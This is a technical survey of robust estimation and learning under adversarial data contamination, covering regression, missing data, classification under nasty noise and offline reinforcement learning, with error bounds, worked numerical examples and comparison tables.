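With about d² records, not knowing the covariance adds little to the error. The learner can estimate the covariance robustly, rescale the features so that κ is close to 1, and run a regression algorithm. For normal features, *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* lists two algorithms, one from 2019 by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart and one from 2025, that achieve an error of ε·log(1/ε) with about d²/ε² records, whatever κ is.

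When the number of records is closer to d, the known fast algorithms do much worse, and their error depends on κ. Gradient descent shows why. In a direction where the features have variance 1/κ, an error in the coefficients produces a gradient only 1/κ times as large as that error. The robust estimate of the gradient is off by about √ε times the whole coefficient error. If √ε exceeds 1/κ, the estimation error can be larger than the true gradient, which explains the requirement that ε be below about 1/κ².

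An algorithm from 2021 measures errors relative to the feature covariance, so it only needs ε to be below about 1/κ. Its error is √(κε), but the original analysis required about d² records. The 2026 paper analyses the same algorithm for normal features and shows that d/ε⁴ records are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With κ = 10, ε = 0.001 and constants set to 1, the error falls from κ√ε = 0.32 to √(κε) = 0.1.

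The paper also gives evidence that this is the best a fast algorithm can do with so few records. Any fast statistical query algorithm with a substantially smaller error must make a query that takes about d² records to simulate. However, the bound divides d² by both √κ and a factor exponential in 1/ε. If that factor is e^(1/ε), it is about 10⁴³ at ε = 0.01, which makes the bound trivial for any realistic d. The bound is informative only if ε is at least of order 1/log d.

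When κ is above about 1/ε, the adversary can hide the relation between x and y from every method that uses only means and covariances. Suppose the clean features have variance 1/κ in the direction of the signal and variance 1 in all other directions. The adversary adds records with a large variance in the signal direction and the opposite correlation with y. In the mixture, the features have identity covariance and no correlation with the response. Such outliers exist exactly when κε ≥ 1 − ε, because otherwise their correlation with y would have to exceed 1 in magnitude.

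The hidden relation still shows up in higher moments, but detecting it takes more data. The paper proves that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data, which cover many spectral methods, need about

min(dε²κ², d²ε²)

records, up to logarithmic factors. With a million features, κ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million records. With fewer, a fast algorithm may be unable to do much better than always answering w = 0. This is evidence against a class of methods and not a proof for all fast algorithms. It is also unknown whether any fast algorithm succeeds with that many records if κ is below √d.

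The table collects the unsquared contamination terms in units of σ. "Known covariance" includes the identity, and the lower bounds allow unlimited computing time.

| Clean data and adversary | Lower bound | Best fast upper bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| k certifiably bounded moments, noise may depend on features | ε^(1−2/k) | ε^(1−2/k), Bakshi and Prasad, 2020 | None in the power of ε |
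| k certifiably bounded moments, independent noise | ε^(1−1/k), if the moment constant may grow as ε falls | ε^(1−1/k), Bakshi and Prasad, 2020 | Open for a fixed constant |
| Four bounded moments, bounded κ, independent noise of bounded variance, intercept allowed | √ε | √ε, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2020 | Constant factor |
| Sub-Gaussian features and noise, known covariance, intercept allowed | ε√(log(1/ε)) | ε·log(1/ε), Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2020 | √(log(1/ε)) |
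| Normal features and noise, known covariance, strong contamination | ε | ε√(log(1/ε)), Pensia and colleagues, 2020 | √(log(1/ε)) |
| Normal features and noise, known covariance, Huber contamination | ε | ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023 | Constant factor |
| Normal features and noise, unknown covariance, about d² records | ε | ε·log(1/ε), 2019 and again 2025 | log(1/ε) |
| Normal features and noise, unknown covariance, about d records, κε small | ε | √(κε), *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, 2026 | √(κ/ε), perhaps unavoidable for fast algorithms |

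## When the adversary may touch only part of the data

The contamination terms described so far never vanish, even with unlimited data, because the adversary can make nearby clean distributions look identical. An adversary who can corrupt only the responses in a regression, or who can only hide records, often can't make them look identical. The error can then fall below ε, and sometimes to zero as the data grow. But in several of these problems the best estimators are too slow to run, and no fast algorithm seems able to match their accuracy. All rates below are for unsquared error, and d is the number of features or coordinates.

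### Corruption that ignores the features

Suppose the features in a regression are clean and standard normal, and the responses have normal noise with standard deviation σ. Each response is corrupted with probability ε. An *oblivious* adversary fixes a distribution of errors in advance, and each corrupted response receives an error drawn from that distribution, regardless of its features.

Such errors cannot tilt the fitted line. If the adversary adds 1,000 to 30% of the responses, positive and negative values of a feature are equally likely to receive the addition, so the errors are unrelated to the feature. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* cites a 2021 result by d'Orsi and colleagues that minimising the Huber loss gives an error of order

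σ√(d/(n(1 − ε)²)),

and that this is optimal. There is no separate contamination term, and the error vanishes even if 90% of the responses are corrupted. At ε = 0.9 the learner needs about 100 times as many records as with clean data. If it knew which tenth was genuine, it would need only ten times as many.

The same paper shows that if n is large compared with d², a learner who does not know ε can still compute a confidence interval for one coefficient, with length of order 1/√(n(1 − ε)²) for σ = 1. For the mean of a normal distribution under Huber contamination, not knowing ε lengthens the interval much more. With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and constants set to 1, the best interval has length 0.02 if the learner knows ε and 0.8 if it does not.

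A computational gap appears if the clean responses contain no noise. Let α = 1 − ε be the clean share. About d/α records then determine the coefficients exactly, but the known fast algorithms need about d/α². Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, proved that fast statistical query algorithms need at least about √d/α², up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and α = 0.01, d/α is 10,000, d/α² is a million, and √d/α² is 100,000. In their hard case, the errors are multiples of a small step but otherwise look normal. An error of exactly zero has probability of order α, but averages over the data are almost the same as with normal noise.

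A different fast algorithm does better if the corrupted responses have only ordinary noise. Compton and Schramm (2026), in *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold*, consider n records, of which m have exact responses and the rest have standard normal noise. In principle, 101 exact responses are enough to recover the coefficients exactly when n is a million and d is 100. Their algorithm needs d^(3/4)·n^(1/4), or 1,000, up to logarithmic factors. Methods that minimise a convex loss, including the Huber loss, fail at exact recovery when m is far below √(dn), or 10,000. A statistical query bound suggests that fast algorithms cannot succeed with far fewer than 1,000 exact responses.

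### Corruption that depends on the features

In many applications the errors do depend on the features. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* allows this while keeping the features clean. For a record with features x, the response comes from the true model with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q_x with probability ε. The paper calls this contamination *adaptive*, but the adversary is weaker than one who inspects the whole sample, because the corrupted responses are selected at random, at the same rate ε for every x, and the adversary chooses only Q_x.

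The paper proved in April 2026 that the best possible error is of order

σ( √(d/n) + ε/√(log(nε²/d + e)) ).

The second term still depends on ε, but it shrinks as n/d grows, so the estimate converges to the truth if ε is a sufficiently small constant. This contradicts Chinot's 2020 claim that an error of order σε was unavoidable in this model. According to the paper, the mistake came from a construction that also changes the distribution of the features.

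The error can fall below σε because the adversary has little power over records with large features. With a single feature, two candidate slopes that differ by δ predict responses δ|x| apart at feature value x. An adversary who controls a share ε of the responses at that x can hide a difference of up to about 2.5εσ, as in estimating a normal mean. If ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, a learner therefore cannot distinguish slopes that differ by 0.01 using records with |x| below about 2.5, but it can using the 1% of records further out. If the slopes differ by 0.005, the learner needs records with |x| above about 5, which make up fewer than one in a million, so each reduction in error requires far more data.

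An estimator can exploit this by discarding the records with small features. *Truncated median regression* keeps those with |x| ≥ t and fits them by least absolute deviations. If n(t) records remain, the error is roughly

(σ/t)·(1/√n(t) + ε).

For a million records, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the paper's choice of t is about 2.15, which keeps about 32,000 records. With constants set to 1, the error is 0.049, compared with 0.101 if the learner uses all the records. Most robust methods trim extreme points, whereas this one keeps only those points. This works only because the adversary cannot forge features. If it could, it would put its outliers among the points the estimator keeps.

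In high dimensions, keeping only the longest feature vectors does not work, because almost all of them have nearly the same length. With 10,000 standard normal features, that length is close to 100. But a record can be extreme in a particular direction, so the optimal estimator uses a modified regression depth that counts, for each direction v, only records with |⟨v, x⟩| ≥ t.

Two candidate coefficient vectors give a lower bound that does not grow with d, so the paper proves the matching lower bound using at least 2^d candidates pointing in different directions. At any x, the adversary can make the response distributions of all the candidates identical if their largest and smallest predictions differ by at most about 2.5εσ. The learner can then tell the candidates apart only from records with unusually large projections, and it needs enough of these records to distinguish 2^d possibilities.

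Heavier-tailed features make the problem easier. For features with Laplace tails, which fall off like e^(−|t|/2), the divisor in the contamination term is the logarithm instead of its square root. At nε²/d = 10,000, the divisor is 9.2 instead of 3.0. Such tails do not improve the optimal rate under Huber contamination of both features and responses.

The improvement over σε disappears if the adversary can vary the corruption rate with x, even if the features stay clean and the average rate is still ε. To hide a difference of δ between two slopes, the adversary needs to corrupt about 0.4δ|x|/σ of the responses at x. This averages 0.32δ/σ over a standard normal feature, so an average corruption rate of ε can hide a difference of about 3.1εσ, however large n is. At ε = 0.01, this attack corrupts almost nothing near x = 0 and about 3.8% of the responses at x = 3. The adaptive model rules it out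 by applying the same cap on the corruption rate at every x. The paper proves that when the corruption rate can vary, the optimal error rate is σ(√(d/n) + ε), which is again linear in ε.

### Clean features that fast algorithms cannot exploit

Ordinary median regression is a linear program, so it is fast, and its error in the adaptive model is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). The evidence is that no fast algorithm can improve much on the ε. To reach an error of σδ with δ well below ε, about

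(d/ε²)·e^(ε²/δ²)

records are enough in principle, with constants in the exponent omitted. A fast statistical query algorithm needs a number of records that grows like d to a power proportional to ε²/δ². The same bound holds for tests based on low-degree polynomials.

If the constants in both exponents were 1, then with d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a target of ε/3, the slow estimator would need about 800 million records and the fast one 10²⁷. The gap is super-polynomial because the information limit is always linear in d, while the power of d in the computational bound grows without limit as the target falls. For an algorithm whose sample size is a fixed power of d, the bound rules out improving on σε by more than a constant factor.

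As in the proof for normal means, the adversary matches low-order moments along a hidden direction, here the direction of the coefficient vector. Among the records with each given response, the moments of the features along this direction must match those of a standard normal distribution. The adversary can change only the responses, so the overall distribution of the features stays fixed. The paper shows that the adversary can match about ε²/δ² moments under this restriction. An algorithm must then examine higher-order moments, and the number of moments of a given order grows like d to the power of that order.

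These lower bounds suggest that clean features let a practitioner use simpler methods but otherwise help little. This is because fast algorithms already reach an error of order σε when Huber contamination also affects the features, at least if the uncontaminated features are normal with known covariance.

### Data that go missing because of their values

An adversary may also have the power to hide records but not alter them. People with depression, for example, are more likely to submit incomplete questionnaires. Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of going missing does not depend on the values, and *missing not at random* if it may depend on them in any way. In the second case, even unlimited data may not determine the mean. If everyone with a score above 10 declines to answer, the data contain no information about how high those scores are.

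*Realizable contamination*, a model introduced in 2024, lies between the two. The adversary chooses a function r(x) between 0 and ε, and a record with value x goes missing with probability r(x). The learner sees how many records are missing. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the density of the observed records is then between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) times the clean density at every point. The lower bound alone would define Huber contamination. The upper bound prevents the adversary from piling up records where clean ones are rare.

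Suppose the adversary wants to hide whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or δ. The two densities differ at x by a factor of about e^(δx), which grows without limit in the tail. Under Huber contamination, the adversary can offset even a huge factor with few corrupted records, because the tail contains so few clean ones. An adversary with a total deletion budget of ε can likewise delete most of a tail. In the realizable model, the adversary can offset a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε) at any point. The floor of order ε therefore comes from the freedom to place corruption anywhere, especially where clean data are sparse. In regression, the cap on the corruption rate at each x limited this freedom in the same way.

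With ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide a shift of 0.05 everywhere except beyond about 2.1 standard deviations from the mean, where 3.6% of the records lie. A shift of 0.02 shows only beyond about 5.3 standard deviations, where there is one record in seven million. Verchand and colleagues proved that for a normal mean with known covariance σ²I, and ε bounded away from 1, the best error is of order

σε/√(log(1 + ε²n/d)).

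For d = 100, ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and constants set to 1, this is 0.047 with a million records and 0.023 with a trillion, so a million times as much data only halves the error. For a fixed ε, the contamination term vanishes as the sample grows, but at realistic sample sizes it is better to treat it as modestly smaller than ε. The more notable gain is that estimation remains possible when ε exceeds 1/2, where Huber contamination makes it impossible.

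The optimal estimator examines the tail in every direction, which takes time exponential in d. Fast algorithms can use moments instead. In one dimension, hiding records changes the average of X^(2k) by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), while a mean shift of ρ multiplies it by at least 1 + kρ². A large enough k therefore reveals any shift, but this simple test needs the 188th power when ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. In d dimensions, Verchand and colleagues use sum-of-squares certificates to control such moments in all directions. For small ε, the number of records their algorithm needs grows like d to a power proportional to ε/ρ².

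They also proved that fast statistical query algorithms need a power of about ε²/ρ², up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The two exponents agree for constant ε but diverge as ε falls. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, proved a similar lower bound and found an algorithm whose sample size nearly matches the bound even for small ε. The algorithm finds the few directions in which some moment looks abnormal and runs the slow tail-based estimator only in those directions. The number of directions does not depend on d, but the running time includes a factor that is doubly exponential in ε²/ρ², up to logarithms.

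A contamination term can vanish slowly without creating a computational gap. Verchand and colleagues also studied regression in which a record's chance of going missing, again at most ε, depends on both its features and its response. The information limit is of the same order as in the adaptive response model, yet minimising a simple convex loss comes within a factor of order log log(n/d) of that limit when ε is small. They also cite work on *mean-shift contamination*, in which a corrupted record is an arbitrary point plus the same normal noise as a clean record. Fast algorithms come close to the limit in that model too.

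The table gives the number of records needed for an error of ρ when ε is a small constant and σ = 1. It omits constants throughout, and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Task and adversary | Enough in principle | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, oblivious errors in noisy responses | d/ρ² | d/ρ² |
| Regression, adaptive errors in responses | d·e^(1/ρ²) | At least d^(1/ρ²), for statistical queries |
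| Regression, records missing because of their values | d·e^(1/ρ²) | Slightly more than d·e^(1/ρ²) |
| Normal mean, records missing because of their values | d·e^(1/ρ²) | d^(1/ρ²), nearly matched by a statistical query bound |
| Normal mean, mean-shift contamination | d/ρ² + e^(1/ρ²) | About the same |

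## Classification: a linear rate and a dispute over a factor of two

In classification, each clean record pairs an input x with a label, + or −, determined by an unknown rule from a known class. The strong adversary may change both inputs and labels. The contamination term in the misclassification probability is proportional to ε, but for more than two decades nobody knew the best constant. Below, γ is the part of the error that more data and computing time can remove.

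### Why the rate is linear

A small share of corrupted records can shift a mean by much more than ε, because a single record can lie far from the others. In classification, by contrast, a mistake on an unusual input adds no more to the error than a mistake on an ordinary one.

Suppose two rules disagree on a set of inputs with probability p. Their labelled data differ only on that set, so the total variation distance between the two data distributions is exactly p. The error of one rule when the other is true is also p, which makes the modulus of continuity as simple as possible.

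An adversary who both deletes and adds records can make two classification rules indistinguishable from the data even when they disagree on a 2ε fraction of inputs. Wherever the rules disagree, any prediction is wrong for one of them, so a classifier's errors against the two rules add up to at least 2ε. At least one of these errors is therefore ε or more, even if the learner has unlimited data and knows the distribution of the inputs.

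### Fixed rules and coin flips

The obvious method picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* why this method's guarantee is 2ε rather than ε. Suppose an adversary has replaced 100 of 10,000 records, so ε is 1%. The true rule makes at most 100 mistakes on the resulting data, so the chosen rule also makes at most 100. But those mistakes may all be on the remaining clean records, and the chosen rule may also be wrong on the 100 clean records that the adversary removed, for a total of 200 mistakes on the original data, or 2%.

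No method that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee a lower error. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002, proved this, and Blanc (2026) recounts their proof in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. Suppose a single input makes up 2% of the clean data, or 200 records, and the adversary flips the labels of 100 of them. The learner sees 100 plus labels and 100 minus labels, whichever label is correct. A fixed rule has to choose one label, and if it chooses wrongly, it errs on 2% of fresh inputs. A classifier that flips a coin each time it receives this input errs on 1%, whichever label is correct.

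If learners chose a label by one coin flip during training, their average error would still be 1%, but half of them would end up with an error of 2%. Flipping a new coin for each prediction removes this risk.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) took 2ε as its target and described a better error as impossible in general. That is correct for fixed rules, but the impossibility depends on some input being common enough to affect the error by itself. If every input is rare, the learner can divide the inputs into many small regions, flip the randomised classifier's coins once for each region, and keep the results. Good and bad luck then nearly cancel across regions. Klivans and colleagues (2026) prove that this turns a randomised classifier into a fixed rule while adding at most γ/2 to the error, both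 for normally distributed inputs and for uniformly random binary inputs with enough features. With γ = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, about 106,000 regions are enough, and 17 binary features provide that many.

### The cost of not knowing the input distribution

Blanc proved that if a randomised learner must succeed for every distribution of the inputs, the best error it can guarantee is (3/2)ε rather than ε.

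The upper bound starts with a weaker adversary. Under *malicious noise*, which is close to Huber contamination, each record is corrupted with probability ε, and the adversary cannot choose which clean records to lose. To split the labels evenly at one input, the adversary needs as many fake records there as clean ones, so the input can have a clean probability of at most ε/(1 − ε). A fixed rule can be wrong on all of that probability, while a coin flip is wrong on half of it. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues came within a factor of 12/7 of this halved error with a reasonable amount of data. To get arbitrarily close, they needed a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. Blanc reached it with about V/γ² records, where V is the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

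A strong adversary also chooses which records to delete. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) converts a learner with error e under malicious noise into one with error of about e(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise. The added ε allows for the learner being wrong on every deleted record. Substituting half of ε/(1 − ε) for e gives a bound of about 3ε/2.

Blanc's lower bound shows that the learner can be wrong on every deleted record. Suppose ε is 0.01, inputs A and B each make up 1% of the clean data, and a million ordinary inputs share the rest. The adversary removes all the records of B. It then adds falsely labeled records, using almost all of its budget on extra copies of A and the rest on just enough copies of B to make B look like an ordinary input.

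In the data, the labels at A are evenly split, so the learner can flip a coin there, which adds 0.5 percentage points to its error rate. But nothing in the data makes the label of B more doubtful than the labels of a million other inputs. Flipping coins for all of them would add about 49 points. Trusting them all adds the full 1 point at B, for a total error rate of 1.5%.

A learner that knows the input distribution can tell that B should make up 1% of the data but is almost absent. It can then flip a coin on B too, which lowers the total error to 1%. If the adversary can change only labels, no inputs go missing, and Blanc gives an algorithm that achieves error ε without knowing the input distribution.

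### How much corruption would each rule need?

For a known input distribution, Blanc's method asks of every candidate rule c how many records the adversary must have changed if c is the true rule. Call the estimated fraction K(c). The learner then looks for one randomised classifier h such that, for every candidate,

error of h when c is true ≤ K(c) + γ.

The more corruption a candidate requires to explain the data, the more the classifier may disagree with it. For the true rule, K is at most about ε, so the error of h is at most about ε + γ, even if the learner doesn't know ε.

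The input that makes up 2% of the data might instead have 150 plus signs and 50 minus signs. If its true label is +, the adversary changed 0.5% of the records, and if it is −, 1.5%. A classifier that predicts − for this input a quarter of the time errs on 0.5% of inputs in the first case and 1.5% in the second. No other frequency satisfies both limits when γ is negligible.

Contradicted labels are not enough to estimate K. Suppose the adversary deletes every record of an input that should make up 1% of the data, and replaces them with correctly labelled records elsewhere. Candidates that disagree only about the missing input then contradict no records at all. An estimate based on labels would require h to have no error against any of them, which is impossible. The estimate therefore also has to register that the inputs have changed. For a set F of inputs, Blanc defines

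K(c, F) = (share of records that contradict c or have their input in F) − (clean probability of F).

If c is the true rule, no clean record contradicts it, so before the attack this difference is zero apart from sampling error. Changing one record in a hundred can raise it by at most 0.01. K(c, F) is therefore a valid lower estimate of the corruption, and the learner can use the F that gives the largest value. In the example, F can be every input except the missing one. F makes up 100% of the data and 99% of the clean distribution, so the estimate is 1% for each candidate, and a coin flip at the missing input is well within the limit.

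We still need to show that a suitable h exists. Suppose first that the learner knows how likely each candidate is to be true, expressed as weights that add up to 1. The best classifier is then the weighted majority vote, and Blanc shows that its average error is no larger than the average estimate of corruption. We can do the calculation one input at a time. Suppose candidates with 80% of the weight label some input + and those with the other 20% label it −.

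1. The majority vote is + and is wrong for 20% of the weight.
2. For candidates that side with the majority, Blanc puts the input in F with probability 0.375. For the others it is never in F. (The general formula is m/(1 + m), where m is the margin of the vote, here 0.6.)
3. Averaged over the candidates, the input is in F with probability 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. This is what a clean input subtracts from the estimate.
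4. A training record with the label + contradicts 20% of the weight and is in F for another 30%, so it adds 0.5. A record with the label − contradicts 80% and adds 0.8.
5. The difference is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which equals the error of the majority vote.

With any other split of the vote, a training record still adds at least 0.5. Because this minimum is the same at every input, the argument works even if the inputs in the corrupted data look nothing like clean ones. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that some randomised classifier meets the limit for all candidates at once, up to a small error.

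This classifier is a random mixture of majority votes among rules in the class, and a random mixture of single rules can fail. Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs, each candidate rule labels exactly one of them +, and ε is 0.01. The adversary flips the label of the one + input, so the learner sees only − labels. Always answering − gives an error of 1%, but no rule in the class does this. Each wrong rule errs on two inputs, and the best random mixture of rules has a worst-case error of 1.98%. A majority vote among any three different rules answers − everywhere, so its error is 1%.

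The method needs about V/γ² labelled records. If the learner does not already know the distribution of the inputs, it also needs V/γ⁴ clean unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors. The method finds the classifier by exhaustive search, and Blanc left open whether a fast algorithm could find it.

### A fast version through online optimisation

Later in 2026, Klivans and colleagues answered this, assuming access to a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on any dataset. Their algorithm replaces the search with many rounds of small corrections. It keeps weights on the candidate rules and does the following in each round.

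1. It takes the majority vote under the current weights as this round's classifier, and uses the same weights to choose the sets F.
2. It gives each candidate a score, equal to the classifier's error against that candidate minus the candidate's estimated corruption. A high score marks a candidate that the classifier serves badly.
3. It calls the subroutine to find a candidate that has scored highly over the rounds so far, and moves some weight to it.

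For each prediction, the final classifier picks one of the rounds at random and uses its vote.

Blanc calculates that the average score under the current weights is never much above zero. Online Frank-Wolfe, an *online optimisation* method, updates the weights. For any sequence of scores, it guarantees that the total weighted score is at most slightly below the total score of any fixed candidate. So no candidate can have an average score much above zero over all rounds. This includes the true rule, although the learner never finds out which candidate that is. The true rule's estimated corruption is at most about ε, so the classifiers' average error is at most ε + γ.

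The subroutine can do step 3 because, once the vote and the sets F are fixed, a candidate's score is a weighted sum of its labels on the data. Maximising the score is therefore the same as minimising mistakes on a reweighted and relabelled dataset.

The algorithm again needs on the order of V/γ² labelled records and V·log(2/γ)/γ⁴ clean unlabelled inputs. For linear rules with 100 features and γ = 0.01, that is about a million labelled records and 50 billion unlabelled ones if the constants are set to 1. The number of subroutine calls grows as 1/γ⁴, and with the constant in the proof it is 8 × 10¹⁷ in this example. The theorem shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings.

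Unlabelled inputs are often easier to collect than labels, but they must come from a source the adversary cannot tamper with. A learner without such a source can use Blanc's algorithm for unknown distributions, which needs only about 1/γ calls. With probability 16/19, its classifier takes the majority vote of seven rules drawn from a learned mixture, and otherwise it uses a single drawn rule. At ε = 0.01, its guarantee is 1.5%, compared with 1% with clean unlabelled data and 2% for plain minimisation of training error.

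### Halfspaces and the price of a polynomial running time

For many classes, the subroutine itself is hard to compute. A *halfspace* is a rule that outputs + when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Finding the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes, for example, is NP-hard in the worst case.

The usual workaround is to approximate the rule by a polynomial in the features and fit that polynomial. This works well against corrupted labels, but even the correct polynomial can take an enormous value at one corrupted input far from the origin, which can ruin the fit. In 2025, Klivans and colleagues solved this problem by filtering the inputs first, and reached an error of 2ε + γ. The 2026 algorithm of Klivans and colleagues maintains a polynomial instead of weights on rules, and filters again in every round with record weights that depend on the current polynomial. Repeated filtering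 is safe because, after a small initial loss, each pass removes at least as many corrupted records as clean ones. The researchers credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with completing the proof for this version, and they then checked the whole proof.

The result is an error of ε + γ for halfspaces with d features, in time

d^(1/γ²),

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, if the inputs are standard normal or uniformly random binary vectors. This is polynomial in d for a fixed γ, but for the total error to be linear in ε, γ must itself be of order ε. At ε = 0.01 the exponent is then about 10,000. Even with ten features and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A much better exponent is unlikely for binary inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that even with corruption limited to labels, an exponent of 1/γ to a power below 2 would give faster algorithms for learning parities from noisy data,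 a problem that has long resisted them.

Their own fully polynomial-time algorithm instead trades accuracy for speed. Its error bound is ε^(1/25), even when only the labels are corrupted. With constants set to 1, this bound is below one half only if ε is below 3 × 10⁻⁸, and an error of 0.1 requires ε to be at most 10⁻²⁵. The best earlier algorithm with a guarantee of this kind, from 2008, took time exponential in a power of 1/γ.

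Much of the loss comes from how the algorithm handles the few features with the largest coefficients. It learns these coefficients from a sample of far fewer than 1/ε records, which is small enough that it probably contains no corrupted labels. If reaching an error of e takes, say, 1/e²⁵ records, a sample of 1/ε records can only reduce the error to ε^(1/25). If the remaining coefficients are of similar size, the combined effect of their features is close to normal noise, and the algorithm can then fit these coefficients to the full data by minimising a convex loss.

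This detour is necessary because the inputs are binary. Algorithms for continuous inputs rely on few inputs lying close to the boundary of a halfspace. This can be far from true for random binary inputs. For example, the sum of two features that are each +1 or −1 is zero half the time.

For log-concave inputs, a family of continuous distributions that includes the normal, a fast algorithm can achieve an error roughly proportional to ε. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) proves that an existing algorithm for halfspaces through the origin tolerates a near-optimal amount of nasty noise, where the limit for an error of e is a contamination rate of e/(1 + e). The algorithm collects its data in several batches, and the paper leaves open whether a fast algorithm can do as well with as few records from a single batch.

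The table compares the guarantees under strong contamination, except in the last row, leaving out γ.

| Method | Contamination term | ε = 0.01 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest training mistakes | 2ε | 0.02 | Subroutine for minimising mistakes |
| Randomised, input distribution unknown | 3ε/2 | 0.015 | About 1/γ calls to the subroutine |
| Randomised, with clean unlabelled inputs | ε | 0.01 | About 1/γ⁴ calls to the subroutine |
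| Polynomials, for halfspaces on normal or binary inputs | ε | 0.01 | Clean unlabelled inputs and time d^(1/γ²) |
| Fully polynomial, for halfspaces on binary inputs, corrupted labels only | ε^(1/25) | 0.83 | Time polynomial in d and 1/γ |

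## Policy learning: lower bounds, and the linear rate under full coverage

Unlike a classifier, a learner that chooses actions influences which inputs it will face. If corrupted data make one bad action look good, the learner may take that action whenever it can, so an error confined to 2% of the training data can spoil all of its decisions.

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to use rewards to learn which actions to take. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner cannot try actions out and has only a log of past decisions. The log might be, for example, a hospital's records of how doctors treated a chronic illness. Each record is a tuple (s, a, r, s′), where s is the patient's state, a is the action the doctor took, r is a reward that measures how well the patient then did, and s′ is the state at the next visit.

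An episode lasts for H steps, and H is the *horizon*. The *value* V_h(s) is the total reward that a policy can expect from step h to the end if it is in state s. Q_h(s, a) is the same total if the policy takes action a first. The two are linked by

Q_h(s, a) = average of r + V_{h+1}(s′),

where the average runs over the rewards and next states that can follow action a in state s.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If there are few states and actions, the learner can keep a table with a separate estimate for each state-action pair. For larger problems, theorists often assume a linear MDP, in which each pair (s, a) has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, with length at most 1. The average reward is ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩, and the probability of moving to s′ is ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩, where θ and μ are unknown. The table is the special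 case in which each pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs.

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues applied strong contamination to this setting, treating each whole tuple as one record. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy has an expected total reward above H. The rates below are for the suboptimality gap, not its square, except in Q-learning, where they are for the error in estimated values.

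### An attack on the least-sampled action

Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order dHε in every linear MDP, even with unlimited data. A case with one state and 50 actions shows why. The horizon is 10, ε is 0.01, and the log has 10,000 records. Some action has at most 200 of the records, no matter how they are spread. We call this action B and assume it has exactly 200.

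Another action, A, pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise pays 0. The remaining 48 actions never pay. There are two possibilities for B:

- B never pays, and the adversary does nothing.
- B pays 1 half of the time. About 100 of its records then show a reward of 1, and the adversary changes them all to 0.

The log looks the same in both cases. The adversary has shifted B's observed reward by dε = 0.5. If B really gives a reward half of the time, always playing A earns 2.5 on average and always playing B earns 5. If B never gives a reward, always playing A still earns 2.5 and always playing B earns nothing. A learner that commits to either action may therefore lose 2.5 of a possible 10, which is dHε/2. A policy that tosses a coin between A and B at each step loses 1.25 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

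(If B pays exactly half of the time, chance decides whether the log contains more than 100 rewards to erase. If B pays slightly less often, the attack almost always succeeds on a large log.)

The general proof arranges many states in a tree. The learner walks down to a leaf and stays there, collecting the disputed reward for roughly half of the episode or more. This argument works only if the learner can stay at the least-sampled pair. The learner can stay at no fewer than half of the pairs in the tree, so restricting the search to those pairs loses at most a factor of two.

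Designing the data collection carefully does not help, because with 50 pairs at least one must have 2% of the data or less. The adversary only needs to change rewards, and it can choose its target from the sampling frequencies without seeing the log. For online learning, where the learner gathers its own data, the best lower bound Zhang and colleagues knew of was only of order Hε.

### Why the dimension matters here

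The contamination term for estimating the mean of a normal distribution is of order ε in any number of dimensions. Every record carries information about every coordinate, so if 1% of the records are corrupt, the other 99% are still informative about whichever direction the adversary attacks.

A record of action A, by contrast, contains no information about the reward of action B. An adversary who puts all the corruption into records of B therefore raises the contamination rate among them from 1% to 50%. With 100 equally common actions, the adversary could replace every record of one action. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust learning is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε.

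The average absolute prediction error over the log is still 0.01, equal to ε, but a policy can choose B at all ten steps. Its loss therefore depends on the largest error, which can be d times the average.

### Robust least-squares value iteration

To get an upper bound, Zhang and colleagues modify a standard method that works backwards from the last step of the episode. If the data cover every feature direction, the modified method runs as follows.

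1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step, and set the value after the last step to zero.
2. Starting with step H, compute a target r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) for every record in that step's part. V̂_{h+1} is the value function estimated for the following step.
3. Fit the targets to the features φ(s, a) by robust linear regression. This gives coefficients ŵ_h.
4. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), ŵ_h⟩, and cut off any estimate below 0 or above H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay on average.
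5. In each state, choose the action with the largest Q̂_h and record its estimate as V̂_h(s). Then move to the step before.

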